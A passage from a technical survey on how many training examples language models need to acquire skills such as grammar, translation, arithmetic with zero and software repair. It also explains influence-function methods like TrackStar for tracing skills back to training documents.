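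Models can learn most of English grammar from a corpus that is tiny by current standards. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared models trained on 1 million to about 30 billion words. With 100 million words, models came within 9 percentage points of human accuracy on grammar questions, and the largest corpus added only 6 points. They learned agreement, as in "the dogs bark", mostly from the first 10 million words, while questions and other long-distance patterns took up to 100 million. But on most language-understanding tasks, they improved fastest beyond a billion words and were still improving at 30 billion. These are old, small models, but the results help explain why Misra and Mahowald's models could manage a rare construction, because their corpus was large enough to teach most of the grammar it draws on.

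### Translation and the bilingual text in web corpora

Early large language models could translate even though their developers hadn't deliberately trained them to. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for an explanation in the training data of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model trained on 780 billion tokens. They split the data into texts of up to 2,048 tokens, each a document or part of one, and found that 1.4% of the texts mixed English with another language and 0.34% contained at least one sentence together with its translation. These texts contained more than 30 million translated pairs across 44 languages, with at least thousands of pairs for each language.

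The researchers then trained smaller models with and without the texts that contained translations, which made up about 0.5% of the training data. For the models trained without them, they substituted other bilingual text, so these models still saw two languages side by side. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. For translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, removing the translations lowered the score from 12.5 to 5.1 for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 24.0 to 22.2 for one with 8 billion. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 1-billion-parameter model lost 5.9 points and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.0.

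Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of weak signals. Even after the researchers removed all the non-English text they could detect, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.3, and almost all of that score came from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Some non-English text had probably slipped through the filter, and related languages share many similar words.

More recent experiments show which bilingual texts matter. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and either French, German or Spanish. They removed all the bilingual documents they found, about 2% of the corpus, and then put back one kind at a time:

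| Training data | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Full web corpus | 22.3 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 |
| Only translated documents put back | 20.2 |
| Only documents that mix languages without translating put back | 12.4 |

Translated documents made up about 14% of the bilingual documents, or roughly 0.3% of the corpus. If they were of average length, that small share still came to about 350 million tokens in each 120-billion-token corpus. Many of the translated documents were thesis abstracts, dictionary pages and holiday listings.

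Without the bilingual documents, models often conveyed the gist of a sentence but lost details. One model translated "his kids" into German as "his family" and left out "immediately" in another sentence. Shao and colleagues found that inside the models, the links between individual words were weaker, while whole sentences with the same meaning still had similar representations. This fits the results on other tasks. Removing the bilingual documents lowered accuracy by about 10% when a question and the text that answered it were in different languages, but by at most 4% on tests of understanding and reasoning. The models could learn to reason separately in each language, but that could not replace knowing which words translate each other.

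The ability also needs upkeep. *Just Go Parallel* reports an experiment in which a model trained on translated text only at the start.

*Just Go Parallel* (2025) found that a model could translate at first but had completely lost the ability at later checkpoints, after the translated text in its training data had run out. Translation quality also varied with how often the words appeared in the training data.

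Text in one language can help a model learn another, even without translations. *Goldfish* (2024) reports that adding other languages can improve a model's performance in a language with little text, particularly if the model is large enough and the languages are related. Something similar may happen with rarely used programming languages, which share ideas such as loops and functions with popular ones. *A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation* (2026) reports that code models train mostly on a few popular languages, such as Python and JavaScript, and perform worse in less common ones. That imbalance alone doesn't show how many programs a model needs in each language.

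### Arithmetic without zero

The filters in the grammar and translation experiments may have missed some direct examples. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) avoided this uncertainty by generating the training problems themselves. They asked whether a model that had learned arithmetic with the digits 1 to 9 could work out how to use zero.

Each problem added or subtracted two to four single-digit numbers, as in 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. None of the 10,000 training problems used zero as one of the numbers or as the whole answer, so the symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20. The main model had 124 million parameters. One version started from scratch, and another had first trained on English web text. The researchers had removed mathematical symbols from that text and turned most numbers into words, so the model learned English from it but almost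 no written arithmetic.

Without examples of zero, neither version learned to use it, even after 50,000 training steps. A much smaller model and one pretrained on unfiltered web text also failed. Two open models with about 1 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, failed too, although their pretraining data certainly included zero. Zeng and colleagues gave these two models new symbols for the digits and operations, and the models did not apply what they had learned about zero to its new symbol.

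The researchers then included between 1 and 1,024 problems involving zero among the 10,000. With 64, the version pretrained on English solved more than 60% of new problems involving zero, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. The version without pretraining needed about twice as many examples to do as well. On average, pretraining reduced the number of examples needed by 48.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 56%. Zeng and colleagues leave open what the English text contributed, such as whether the model used words like "nothing".

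Each of the 64 examples of zero appeared about 160 times during training, for around 10,000 exposures in total, because the models trained for 25,000 steps on batches of 64 problems, or 160 passes through the training set. The examples also made up 0.64% of the training problems, a far larger share than a rare skill would have in a pretraining corpus. The experiment shows that a few distinct examples can be enough, but not how many documents would teach the same thing in pretraining.

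When the researchers left out each digit in turn, the models did best with those in the middle of the range and worst with 0, 9 and 1. In base 8, where 7 is the highest digit, the hardest were 0, 7 and 1. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models can work out a missing digit's value more easily when it lies between familiar digits than when it lies beyond them. The mistakes from one run support this, and they show that the model had learned to add and subtract but had not learned what value the missing digit stood for. When that digit was 7, 89% of the wrong answers to problems containing it were what the model would get by reading 7 as 6. When it was 0, 41% matched reading it as 4 and 35% matched reading it as 5.

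### When success depends on familiar numbers

A model can also appear to have a general skill while relying on familiar cases. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this with GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters and public training data. They had it multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, and counted how often each number appeared in the training data. They then calculated

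$$\Delta=\text{accuracy on the most frequent 10\%}-\text{accuracy on the least frequent 10\%}$$

A model that had learned a general method for multiplication should be about as accurate with rare numbers as with common ones. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the products right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for numbers that were common in its training data than for rare ones. It was more than 20 points more accurate when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23. The gap grew to 90 points when the researchers measured how often a number appeared within a few words of the correct answer. For addition, the model got 88% of the answers right, and the gap by number frequency was only 17 points. Converting decades into years, which only requires putting a zero on the end, showed almost no gap once the model had eight worked examples.

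These are correlations, and some of the gap could arise because small or round numbers are both more common and easier to multiply. Too little exposure to the numbers themselves is an unlikely explanation, since even the "rare" ones appeared millions of times. The larger gap for numbers that appeared near their answers suggests that GPT-J was partly recalling products it had seen rather than calculating them.

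The finding comes from an early model that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Zeng and colleagues note that writing out these steps greatly improves models' arithmetic, and that by 2025 models trained to reason this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Razeghi and colleagues' method is still useful because a single average score can't show whether a model has learned a general skill or memorized many cases.

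### What the direct examples had to supply

The cases differ less in how complicated the skill is than in what the rest of the training data left out:

| Skill | Already available from other text | Left for direct examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting "a beautiful five days" | Plural amounts treated as singular, typical word order | Very little | Worked on new phrases without any examples |
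| Arithmetic with zero | Addition and subtraction of other digits | The value of one symbol | Worked on most new problems after 64 examples |
| Translation | Grammar and vocabulary of each language | Thousands of links between words | Gist without translations, details only with them |
| Multiplication in GPT-J | The numbers and what the question means | A method, or else each separate product | Worked mainly for common numbers |

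For each of the first two skills, a model lacked at most one thing, and once it had learned that, it could apply it to every new case. Translation and multiplication took far more text because the model had to learn many separate things. Knowing that "Kinder" means "children" doesn't help a model translate "immediately" into German, and a model without a method of multiplication can't get from 24 × 18 to 23 × 18. A model learns such things as it learns facts, through exposures to each one. This may be why the word-level links in translation depended so heavily on direct examples.

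On this view, a skill can take fewer documents to learn when the rest of the corpus is larger or the model is better at using indirect evidence. The smaller losses in Briakou and colleagues' larger model suggest the second effect. Attribution studies also support this view where they link a model's reasoning to documents that demonstrate a procedure on different problems. However, the skills tested here were narrow, and every model had plenty of related material. Models trained without any code or advanced mathematics start with much larger gaps.

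## Teaching a skill that pretraining left out

A developer can try to teach a model a skill that pretraining left out by fine-tuning it on examples. In some published results, fine-tuning on about a thousand worked solutions has taken models from failing most competition mathematics problems to solving at least half of them. Those models had read a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, so the examples may only have brought out an ability they already had. Models whose pretraining data researchers deliberately restricted give a better idea of how many examples it takes to teach a new skill.

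### Large gains from small sets of examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers. People judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Adding 30 example conversations raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

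In 2025, three papers reported similar results for mathematics. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues) and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues) fine-tuned the same model on long worked solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training raises the probability of those that a grader marks correct.

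| Study | Starting model | Training examples | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 worked solutions | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 worked solutions | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| One-example reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 problem with its answer | MATH-500 | 36.0% | 73.6% |

The two scores for the same untrained model differ because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the teams ran the test differently. Muennighoff and colleagues picked their 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on the whole pool gave 53%, one problem more than training on the chosen 1,000, while training on 1,000 random examples from it gave 37%.

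The third study used a single problem, but the model practised on it for many training steps. Wang and colleagues estimate that all but 8.6 of the 37.6 percentage points gained came from learning to present answers in the form the grader expected.

### Was the skill already there?

One problem and its answer can't contain the methods for hundreds of other problems in algebra, geometry and probability. If training on it improves a model's work on all of these, the model must have learned the methods elsewhere, most likely in pretraining. Ye and colleagues found support for this when they fine-tuned Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size with weaker pretraining in mathematics, on the same examples. It solved only about 10% of the AIME problems.

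In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded only correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so they can only have changed how the model used what it had already learned. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. Qwen may have already learned some of the test itself, since it could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word.

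The word "already" hides a difficulty, however. A model might solve a certain problem once in a thousand attempts, and it's unclear whether that amounts to having the skill. Researchers therefore often give a model many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100). Training that only makes a model use its best methods more consistently should raise its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) much more than its pass@100.

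Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, reported success rates for software repair in a single attempt and in 100 attempts. The test was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model runs commands, reads their output and edits files until it submits a change, which the project's own tests then check. Without special training, a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters solved 4.0% of the problems in a single attempt and 25.1% in 100 attempts. After fine-tuning on 400,000 transcripts of a stronger model's work, a model of that size solved 26.8% and 60.2%. Greater consistency could explain most of the single-attempt gain. It explains the 100-attempt gain less easily, because the fine-tuned model solved many problems that the model without fine-tuning had failed 100 times.

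Even this doesn't prove the model learned something new, since the untrained model might have succeeded on its thousandth attempt. A clearer test needs a model whose training data never contained the skill.

### A model that had never seen a computer program

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court judgments. They also trained a twin with the same design and amount of computing on modern web pages, some of which contain code. A small amount of later text got past the first model's date filter, but the examples they give concern politics and war, not programming.

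Levine and colleagues tested talkie, its twin and smaller pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises in Python. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a model passed an exercise if at least one of 100 attempts worked. The models trained on old text improved slowly with size and training but did far worse than the modern ones. Even the best of the modern models passed no more than about a quarter of the exercises.

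Every correct program from the old-text models was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the exercise was to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues see this as a hint that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that copies programs with small random changes could also produce the correct one in 100 attempts.

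The missing code probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the twins. Old books have to be scanned before a model can train on them, and scanning garbles many words. Levine and colleagues separately found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts as from human transcriptions, and 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. Talkie still came close to its twin on basic language and number tasks, so it had a reasonable foundation for learning to program, but a few examples in a prompt weren't enough for it to do so.

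### Learning to repair software from 100,000 transcripts

In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm trained talkie on far more data: 100,000 transcripts from SWE-smith, a collection of practice tasks in software repair. In each transcript, an agent reads a description of a fault, looks through the code, edits it and runs tests. The longest text in training was 65,536 tokens. If no transcript exceeded that length, the set came to at most 6.6 billion tokens, or 2.5% of talkie's pretraining tokens.

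ricdomolm then tested the model on 446 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, in five separate runs. It solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 of them, an average of 4.48%. The first successful fix reportedly came after only about 250 transcripts, but the model card does not include that figure. If it is right, it shows how soon a success became possible, which is a much lower bar than solving even one task in twenty.

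The web-trained twin, ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder*, went through the same fine-tuning and solved 31, 23 and 23 tasks in three runs, an average of 5.75%. Two of those runs equalled talkie's best, so it's uncertain whether the twin is better. Repeated runs of one model also don't show how much the result would change if ricdomolm repeated the fine-tuning.

This is much stronger evidence of new learning than the mathematics results. Talkie had no knowledge of modern programming for the training to draw out, yet it learned to navigate a code repository and sometimes fix it. Its English and its tendency to follow instructions may have carried over from pretraining, but its ability to use Python and a command line must have come from the transcripts.

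Pretraining data probably still matters after 100,000 examples, despite the small gap between the twins. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), 71,498 transcripts raised a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters from 22% to 60% on SWE-bench Verified. Olmedo's 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 18.6% after 400,000 transcripts, four times talkie's score with about an eighth of the parameters. The transcripts differed in number and quality, but the Qwen models were also pretrained on vastly more text than the twins, much of it code. Talkie's twin was pretrained on 260 billion tokens of general web pages, so it is a poor stand-in for a model trained on a lot of code. Both twins probably solved only the easiest tasks, which would hide much of the difference between them. The top score listed in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) is 97%.

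### A model that stayed near primary-school level

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) restricted a model's pretraining data by difficulty instead of date. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and kept only material suitable for American pupils up to Grade 5 (about age 11). Their filters removed pages with too many words that children learn late, pages that a trained classifier assigned to higher grades, and pages with symbols used in topics such as quadratic equations or calculus. The filters were so strict that in one check they also discarded about 65% of genuine primary-school texts.

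LittleLearner, a model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a filtered corpus of 88 billion tokens. A control model of the same size trained on unfiltered pages. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, LittleLearner replied that it is a cat with two faces, while the control described the thought experiment.

Li and colleagues then tried to push the model past Grade 5 mathematics. They measured progress with MathCAMPS, a set of generated problems that match the American curriculum grade by grade. None of the usual methods worked well:

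- **Larger models.** They compared models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. Size helped a great deal up to Grade 5 and somewhat in Grades 6 and 7, whose problems still resemble primary-school arithmetic. In Grade 8 it had essentially no effect.
- **Examples in the prompt.** Three worked solutions for each type of problem made the answers shorter and helped slightly up to Grade 5, but not beyond. Written explanations had no effect at any level.
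- **Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** Together these clearly improved results up to Grade 5 but only modestly beyond it. The control improved much more on the advanced problems, so the gap between the two models widened.

More attempts did not close the gap either. Given 1,024 tries at each Grade 8 problem, LittleLearner solved fewer than half as many as the control. Li and colleagues sum up their findings as "Elicitation, not acquisition," meaning that the methods improved what the curriculum had taught but added little to it.

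The smallest LittleLearner's one advantage over the control of the same size was on primary-school problems, and it disappeared at larger sizes. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to algebra and calculus not competing for the small model's capacity. Facts and web text competed in a similar way in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

### Why talkie progressed further

With examples in the prompt, the two models behaved much alike. Talkie wrote almost nothing beyond one-line programs and small edits, and LittleLearner did not improve on advanced problems. Their results differed only after further training, which was very different for each model.

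Talkie was trained on 100,000 demonstrations of the skill it would later need. LittleLearner's fine-tuning, by contrast, used only material up to Grade 5. Harder problems appeared only in one version of its reinforcement learning, where the model had to find the solutions itself. Li and colleagues found no difference between that version and one that used only primary-school problems.

The algorithm they used, GRPO, helps explain why. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and each receives a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then compares each reward with the others in the group:

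$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r is the reward and G is the number of answers in the group. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If every answer is wrong, all the rewards are equal, so A is set to zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Suppose each group has eight answers. A model that solves a problem 36% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 97% of groups, so it can learn from nearly every group. A model that solves the problem once in a thousand attempts will do so in only 0.8% of groups. This is why reinforcement learning can achieve much more with one problem that a model sometimes solves than with thousands that it rarely or never solves. LittleLearner's success rate on individual Grade 8 problems was probably too low for reinforcement learning to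 start improving it.

The contrast is also smaller than the measures make it look. Talkie's 4.48% seems impressive because the model started from nothing, while LittleLearner's modest gains seem disappointing next to a control trained on secondary-school mathematics. If LittleLearner had gained four or five points on Grade 8 problems, readers would hardly have said it had learned the skill.

| Model | What pretraining left out | What came afterwards | Result |
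|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | All modern programming | A few Python functions in the prompt | One-line programs and small edits |
| talkie | All modern programming | 100,000 repair transcripts | 4.48% of repair tasks |
| LittleLearner | Mathematics above Grade 5 | Three worked solutions in the prompt | No gain above Grade 5 |
| LittleLearner | Mathematics above Grade 5 | Grade 5 fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on problems of all levels | Small gain above Grade 5 |

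LittleLearner's results therefore show that prompts, practice and size are poor substitutes for demonstrations, not that a model can't acquire a skill after pretraining. Fine-tuning LittleLearner on tens of thousands of worked Grade 8 solutions would make for a fairer comparison with talkie. Li and colleagues propose a similar experiment, introducing a topic such as negative numbers and measuring how much data the model needs to learn it. They also caution that their largest model has only 5 billion parameters and that bigger ones may learn more from examples in a prompt.

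### Coding transcripts without general pretraining

If talkie learned programming from transcripts, it might have had little need for its 260 billion tokens of old text. Two projects have tested how much a model can learn from transcripts alone.

The nanoswe project trained five models from random weights on repair transcripts only, after removing every transcript from the 12 software projects that SWE-bench draws on. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.54% with 540 million parameters to 5.0% with 1.38 billion and 11.0% with 5.67 billion. The 1.38-billion-parameter model had about the same success rate as talkie, although it had roughly a ninth as many parameters and no general pretraining.

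Talkie may still have needed fewer transcripts because it had already learned English from the old text. nanoswe's collection held 1.58 million transcripts, nearly 16 times as many as talkie's. A nanoswe model with 2.82 billion parameters, which solved 8.47% of the tasks, trained on about 13.4 billion tokens, at least twice as many as talkie's transcripts can have contained. Training a model of talkie's size and design on its 100,000 transcripts alone would show how much the old text contributed, but nobody has done this.

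In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) tried to find the smallest model that could repair real software. Every model trained once on the same 1,756,559 sessions with coding agents, about 63 to 65 billion tokens. Chai compared a standard design with an improved one, choosing the improvements by how well models with them predicted the commands and edits in sessions from projects not in the training data. Chai tested the models on 91 of the easier SWE-bench Verified tasks, each of which at least three earlier small models had solved.

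| Parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary | Tasks solved, standard design | Tasks solved, improved design |
|---|---|---|
| About 23 million | 0 of 91 | 3 of 91 |
| About 340 million | 15 of 91 | 23 of 91 |
| About 905 million | 25 of 91 | 34 of 91 |

A model with about 23 million such parameters is smaller than any of the models in Chang and colleagues' studies of pretraining. In one of its three successes, the model fixed a bug in xarray, a Python library for scientific data. A function returned a dataset's original table of attributes instead of a copy, so changing the result also changed the original. The model found and fixed the fault in 25 steps, but the bug report had already suggested returning a copy. Even 34 solved tasks would be only 7% of the 484 that Chai could grade.

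These transcripts all serve one narrow purpose, but their content is varied. They average about 37,000 tokens each and include bug reports in English, long stretches of code, error messages and the agent's comments on its own work. Training on 1.76 million of them exposes a model to a great deal of Python and a fair amount of English. The result shows that a large supply of demonstrations can replace general text if the task is narrow enough. It is not evidence that a few examples can teach programming from nothing.

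A model trained on a narrow skill can perform poorly outside it. According to nanoswe's developers, their model answers ordinary requests with shell commands, patches or meaningless output, and it needs the same kind of tools it used in training. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and web research, describes a similar problem in fine-tuning. Training on agent transcripts alone made the model worse at interacting, and the report concludes that it also needed general data.

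### The same documents during pretraining or afterwards

A developer with a limited set of specialist documents can save them for fine-tuning or also mix them into pretraining. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* compared the two approaches using three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs. The researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, some on general text alone and others on a mix containing between 0.1% and 5% specialist documents. They then fine-tuned all the models on the specialist documents until results on unseen documents of the same kind stopped improving.

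The number of passes through the specialist collection during pretraining is

$$E=\frac{T\delta}{|D|}$$

where T is the total number of pretraining tokens, δ is the specialist share and |D| is the size of the collection. At a share of 5%, this gives 10 billion divided by 300 million, or about 33 passes. Models that had seen the documents in pretraining did better after fine-tuning in every field:

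| Field | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The third column shows how much less pretraining models needed to reach the same loss as those that saw the specialist documents only in fine-tuning. The last column compares the smaller models with one three times as large that saw the documents only in fine-tuning. For proofs, the smaller model did better.

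Loss fell by at most 2%, but at 200 billion tokens, accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on a multiple-choice version of a mathematics test and by up to 4 on a music theory test.

DatologyAI's explanation is that models can train on a document many more times in pretraining than in fine-tuning before the repetition becomes harmful. In fine-tuning, every batch consists of specialist documents, and after about five passes the models began to memorize them and perform worse on new ones. In pretraining, the same documents fill only a small part of each batch, and the surrounding text keeps the model from fitting them too closely. A model that had already made 33 passes over the documents in pretraining overfitted less in fine-tuning than one that had not trained on them before. It also needed less adjustment, so it forgot less of its general knowledge.

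The benefit is larger when the specialist material is less familiar to the model. DatologyAI trained small models to translate from English to Japanese and varied the share of Japanese in their ordinary pretraining text. Including translations in pretraining reduced the final loss by about 2% when that share was 10%, and by about 5% when it was 0.1%.

All the models went through fine-tuning, and those that also trained on the documents during pretraining had more total exposure to them, so the results don't directly compare pretraining with fine-tuning. But more fine-tuning passes would not have closed the gap, since they made the fine-tuning-only models worse. For a fixed set of documents, the best results came from using them in both stages.

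The best time to add specialist data during pretraining depends on how much of it there is. DatologyAI generally advises adding it as early as possible, but found that smaller collections worked better when introduced later. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that their models retained data inserted late better than data inserted early.

Even these collections are large compared with the number of documents that describe a rare skill. At the average length of a web document, 300 million tokens is about 220,000 documents. A few hundred documents spread through trillions of tokens would be so far apart that a model might forget most of each one before seeing the next. Fine-tuning puts them together, so it probably needs far fewer documents to produce a visible effect, though the model may learn to handle little beyond cases that closely resemble the examples.

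## Tracing a skill back to its training documents

Data attribution starts from text a trained model has written and estimates how much each training document contributed to it, whereas injection and removal experiments start from chosen documents and measure what a model learns from them. If attribution worked perfectly, a researcher could pick any skill, list the documents behind it and count them.

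### Searching for matching text

The simplest approach is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does this for the Olmo models, whose training data is public. The tool finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word somewhere in trillions of training tokens, and shows the documents that contain them. In one example, a model correctly solved a combinatorics competition problem, and one step of its calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared verbatim in its post-training data.

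A match shows that the model could have learned the words from that document, but the model might have written them without it, since many other documents may have led to the same words. The lack of a match is even less informative, because light rewording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts the match, so the tool did well on pieces of 7 tokens but fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a competing method on pieces longer than 15.

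Matches can also miss the most important part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to a model's answers to moral questions and found little overlap with the training data. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its final decisions. Because a skill applies to new cases, tracing it requires measuring each document's effect.

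### From retraining to influence functions

The ideal way to measure a document's effect is to retrain the model without that document. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that this is infeasible for any interesting number of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

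Suppose training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss over N documents. Each document pulls the parameters in the direction that would lower its own loss, and at the lowest point these pulls cancel out. Deleting document d removes its pull, so the lowest point moves slightly. The distance depends on how firmly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. The curvature matrix H measures this by recording how steeply the average loss climbs when the parameters move in each direction. To a first approximation, the parameters shift by

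$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

where ∇L(d) is the gradient of the document's loss, a list of how much that loss changes when each parameter increases slightly. To find the effect on a query q, meaning a prompt together with the model's answer, researchers multiply this shift by the gradient of the query's loss. Without the factor 1/N, the result is the document's influence:

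$$I(d,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

With this sign convention, a positive score means the document made the answer more likely, and deleting the document would raise the loss on the answer by about I/N.

Suppose a model with two parameters is trained on 1,000 documents, then asked to convert a date in the invented calendar from the start of this report. The first parameter supports arithmetic in general. Many documents depend on it, so its curvature is 10. The second matters mainly for the calendar and has a curvature of 1. The gradient of the query's loss is (1, 1), so the loss is equally sensitive to both parameters.

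For the page that explains the calendar's rule, let the gradient also be (1, 1). Dividing each number by the curvature gives (0.1, 1), and multiplying by the query's gradient gives 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Deleting the page would therefore shift the parameters by 0.0001 and 0.001 and raise the loss on the answer by about 0.0011. The same calculation for three other documents gives:

| Document | Gradient | Score without curvature | Influence | Influence after normalization |
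|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page with the calendar's rule | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| Worksheet on division | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Page with a wrong rule | (1, −1) | 0 | −0.9 | −0.82 |
| Very long, unrelated page | (30, −1) | 29 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

Accounting for curvature greatly reduces the worksheet's influence, which would otherwise seem twice as large as that of the page with the rule. Many other documents also constrain the arithmetic parameter, so deleting one worksheet hardly changes it. The long page still ranks first because its gradient is so large. The last column shows the results after normalization, which corrects for this.

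The formula holds only for small changes near the lowest point of the loss, which pretraining never quite reaches. Ruis and colleagues use a variant for models that have not fully converged. They tested the method on a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. Removing the documents with the highest influence and retraining lowered the model's accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. This supports the method for fine-tuning but doesn't show that the method is equally accurate for pretraining.

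### Scoring hundreds of millions of passages

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full curvature matrix would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries, far too many to store. The gradients also take so much computing that, according to Ruis and colleagues, ranking all the pretraining data for a single query takes about as much as pretraining itself.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, reduced these costs with a method called TrackStar. (This is a different team from the one that measured how quickly models forget injected facts.) They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and every one of the 365 million passages in its training corpus, a total of 160 billion tokens. TrackStar has three main parts:

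- **Gradient projection.** The method compresses each passage's gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 random combinations of them, which roughly preserve the angles between gradients. The researchers calculate these once and reuse them for every query. The stored gradients still take up 87 terabytes.
- **Approximate curvature.** The method divides each part of a gradient by its typical size, which the optimizer has already estimated during training. After compression, it applies a much smaller matrix that records which parts of the gradients tend to be large together. This matrix also plays down the parts that all the test questions share, so that passages don't score highly just for resembling the form of a question.
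- **Normalization.** The method scales every corrected gradient to length 1, as in the last column of the calendar example.

In symbols, if Ḡ is a gradient after all three steps, the score is

$$I(d,q)=\bar G(d)\cdot\bar G(q)$$

A method that works on a small collection can fail on a large one. *TRAK* (2023) introduced an earlier way of compressing gradients and tested it on tracing facts. Chang and colleagues used their own version of TRAK to search about 300 candidate sentences for the ones that stated a given fact, and it scored 0.401 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001.

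*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) works backward from a model's output to estimate which training texts influenced it. The method adjusts the finished model to make that output more likely and less likely, then measures how much the model's loss on each training text changes. It treats the texts whose loss changes most as the most influential.

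### Passages that state a fact may have little influence

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to look for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located. They judged the ten highest-scoring passages for each fact by two standards. One was whether the passages stated the fact. The ranking score is 1 if the first such passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The other was whether the passages affected the model. The researchers trained the finished model on one passage for a single step and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They compared TrackStar with a keyword search and with simpler versions of itself:

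| Method | Ranking score for passages that state the fact | Rise in the answer's probability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gradients, no curvature matrix or normalization | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Gradients with normalization | 0.252 | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 |

Keyword search was twice as good at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more than 2.5 times as much effect. Errors in the keyword search don't explain this. In a separate test, one training step on a Wikipedia sentence already labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for a sentence TrackStar picked.

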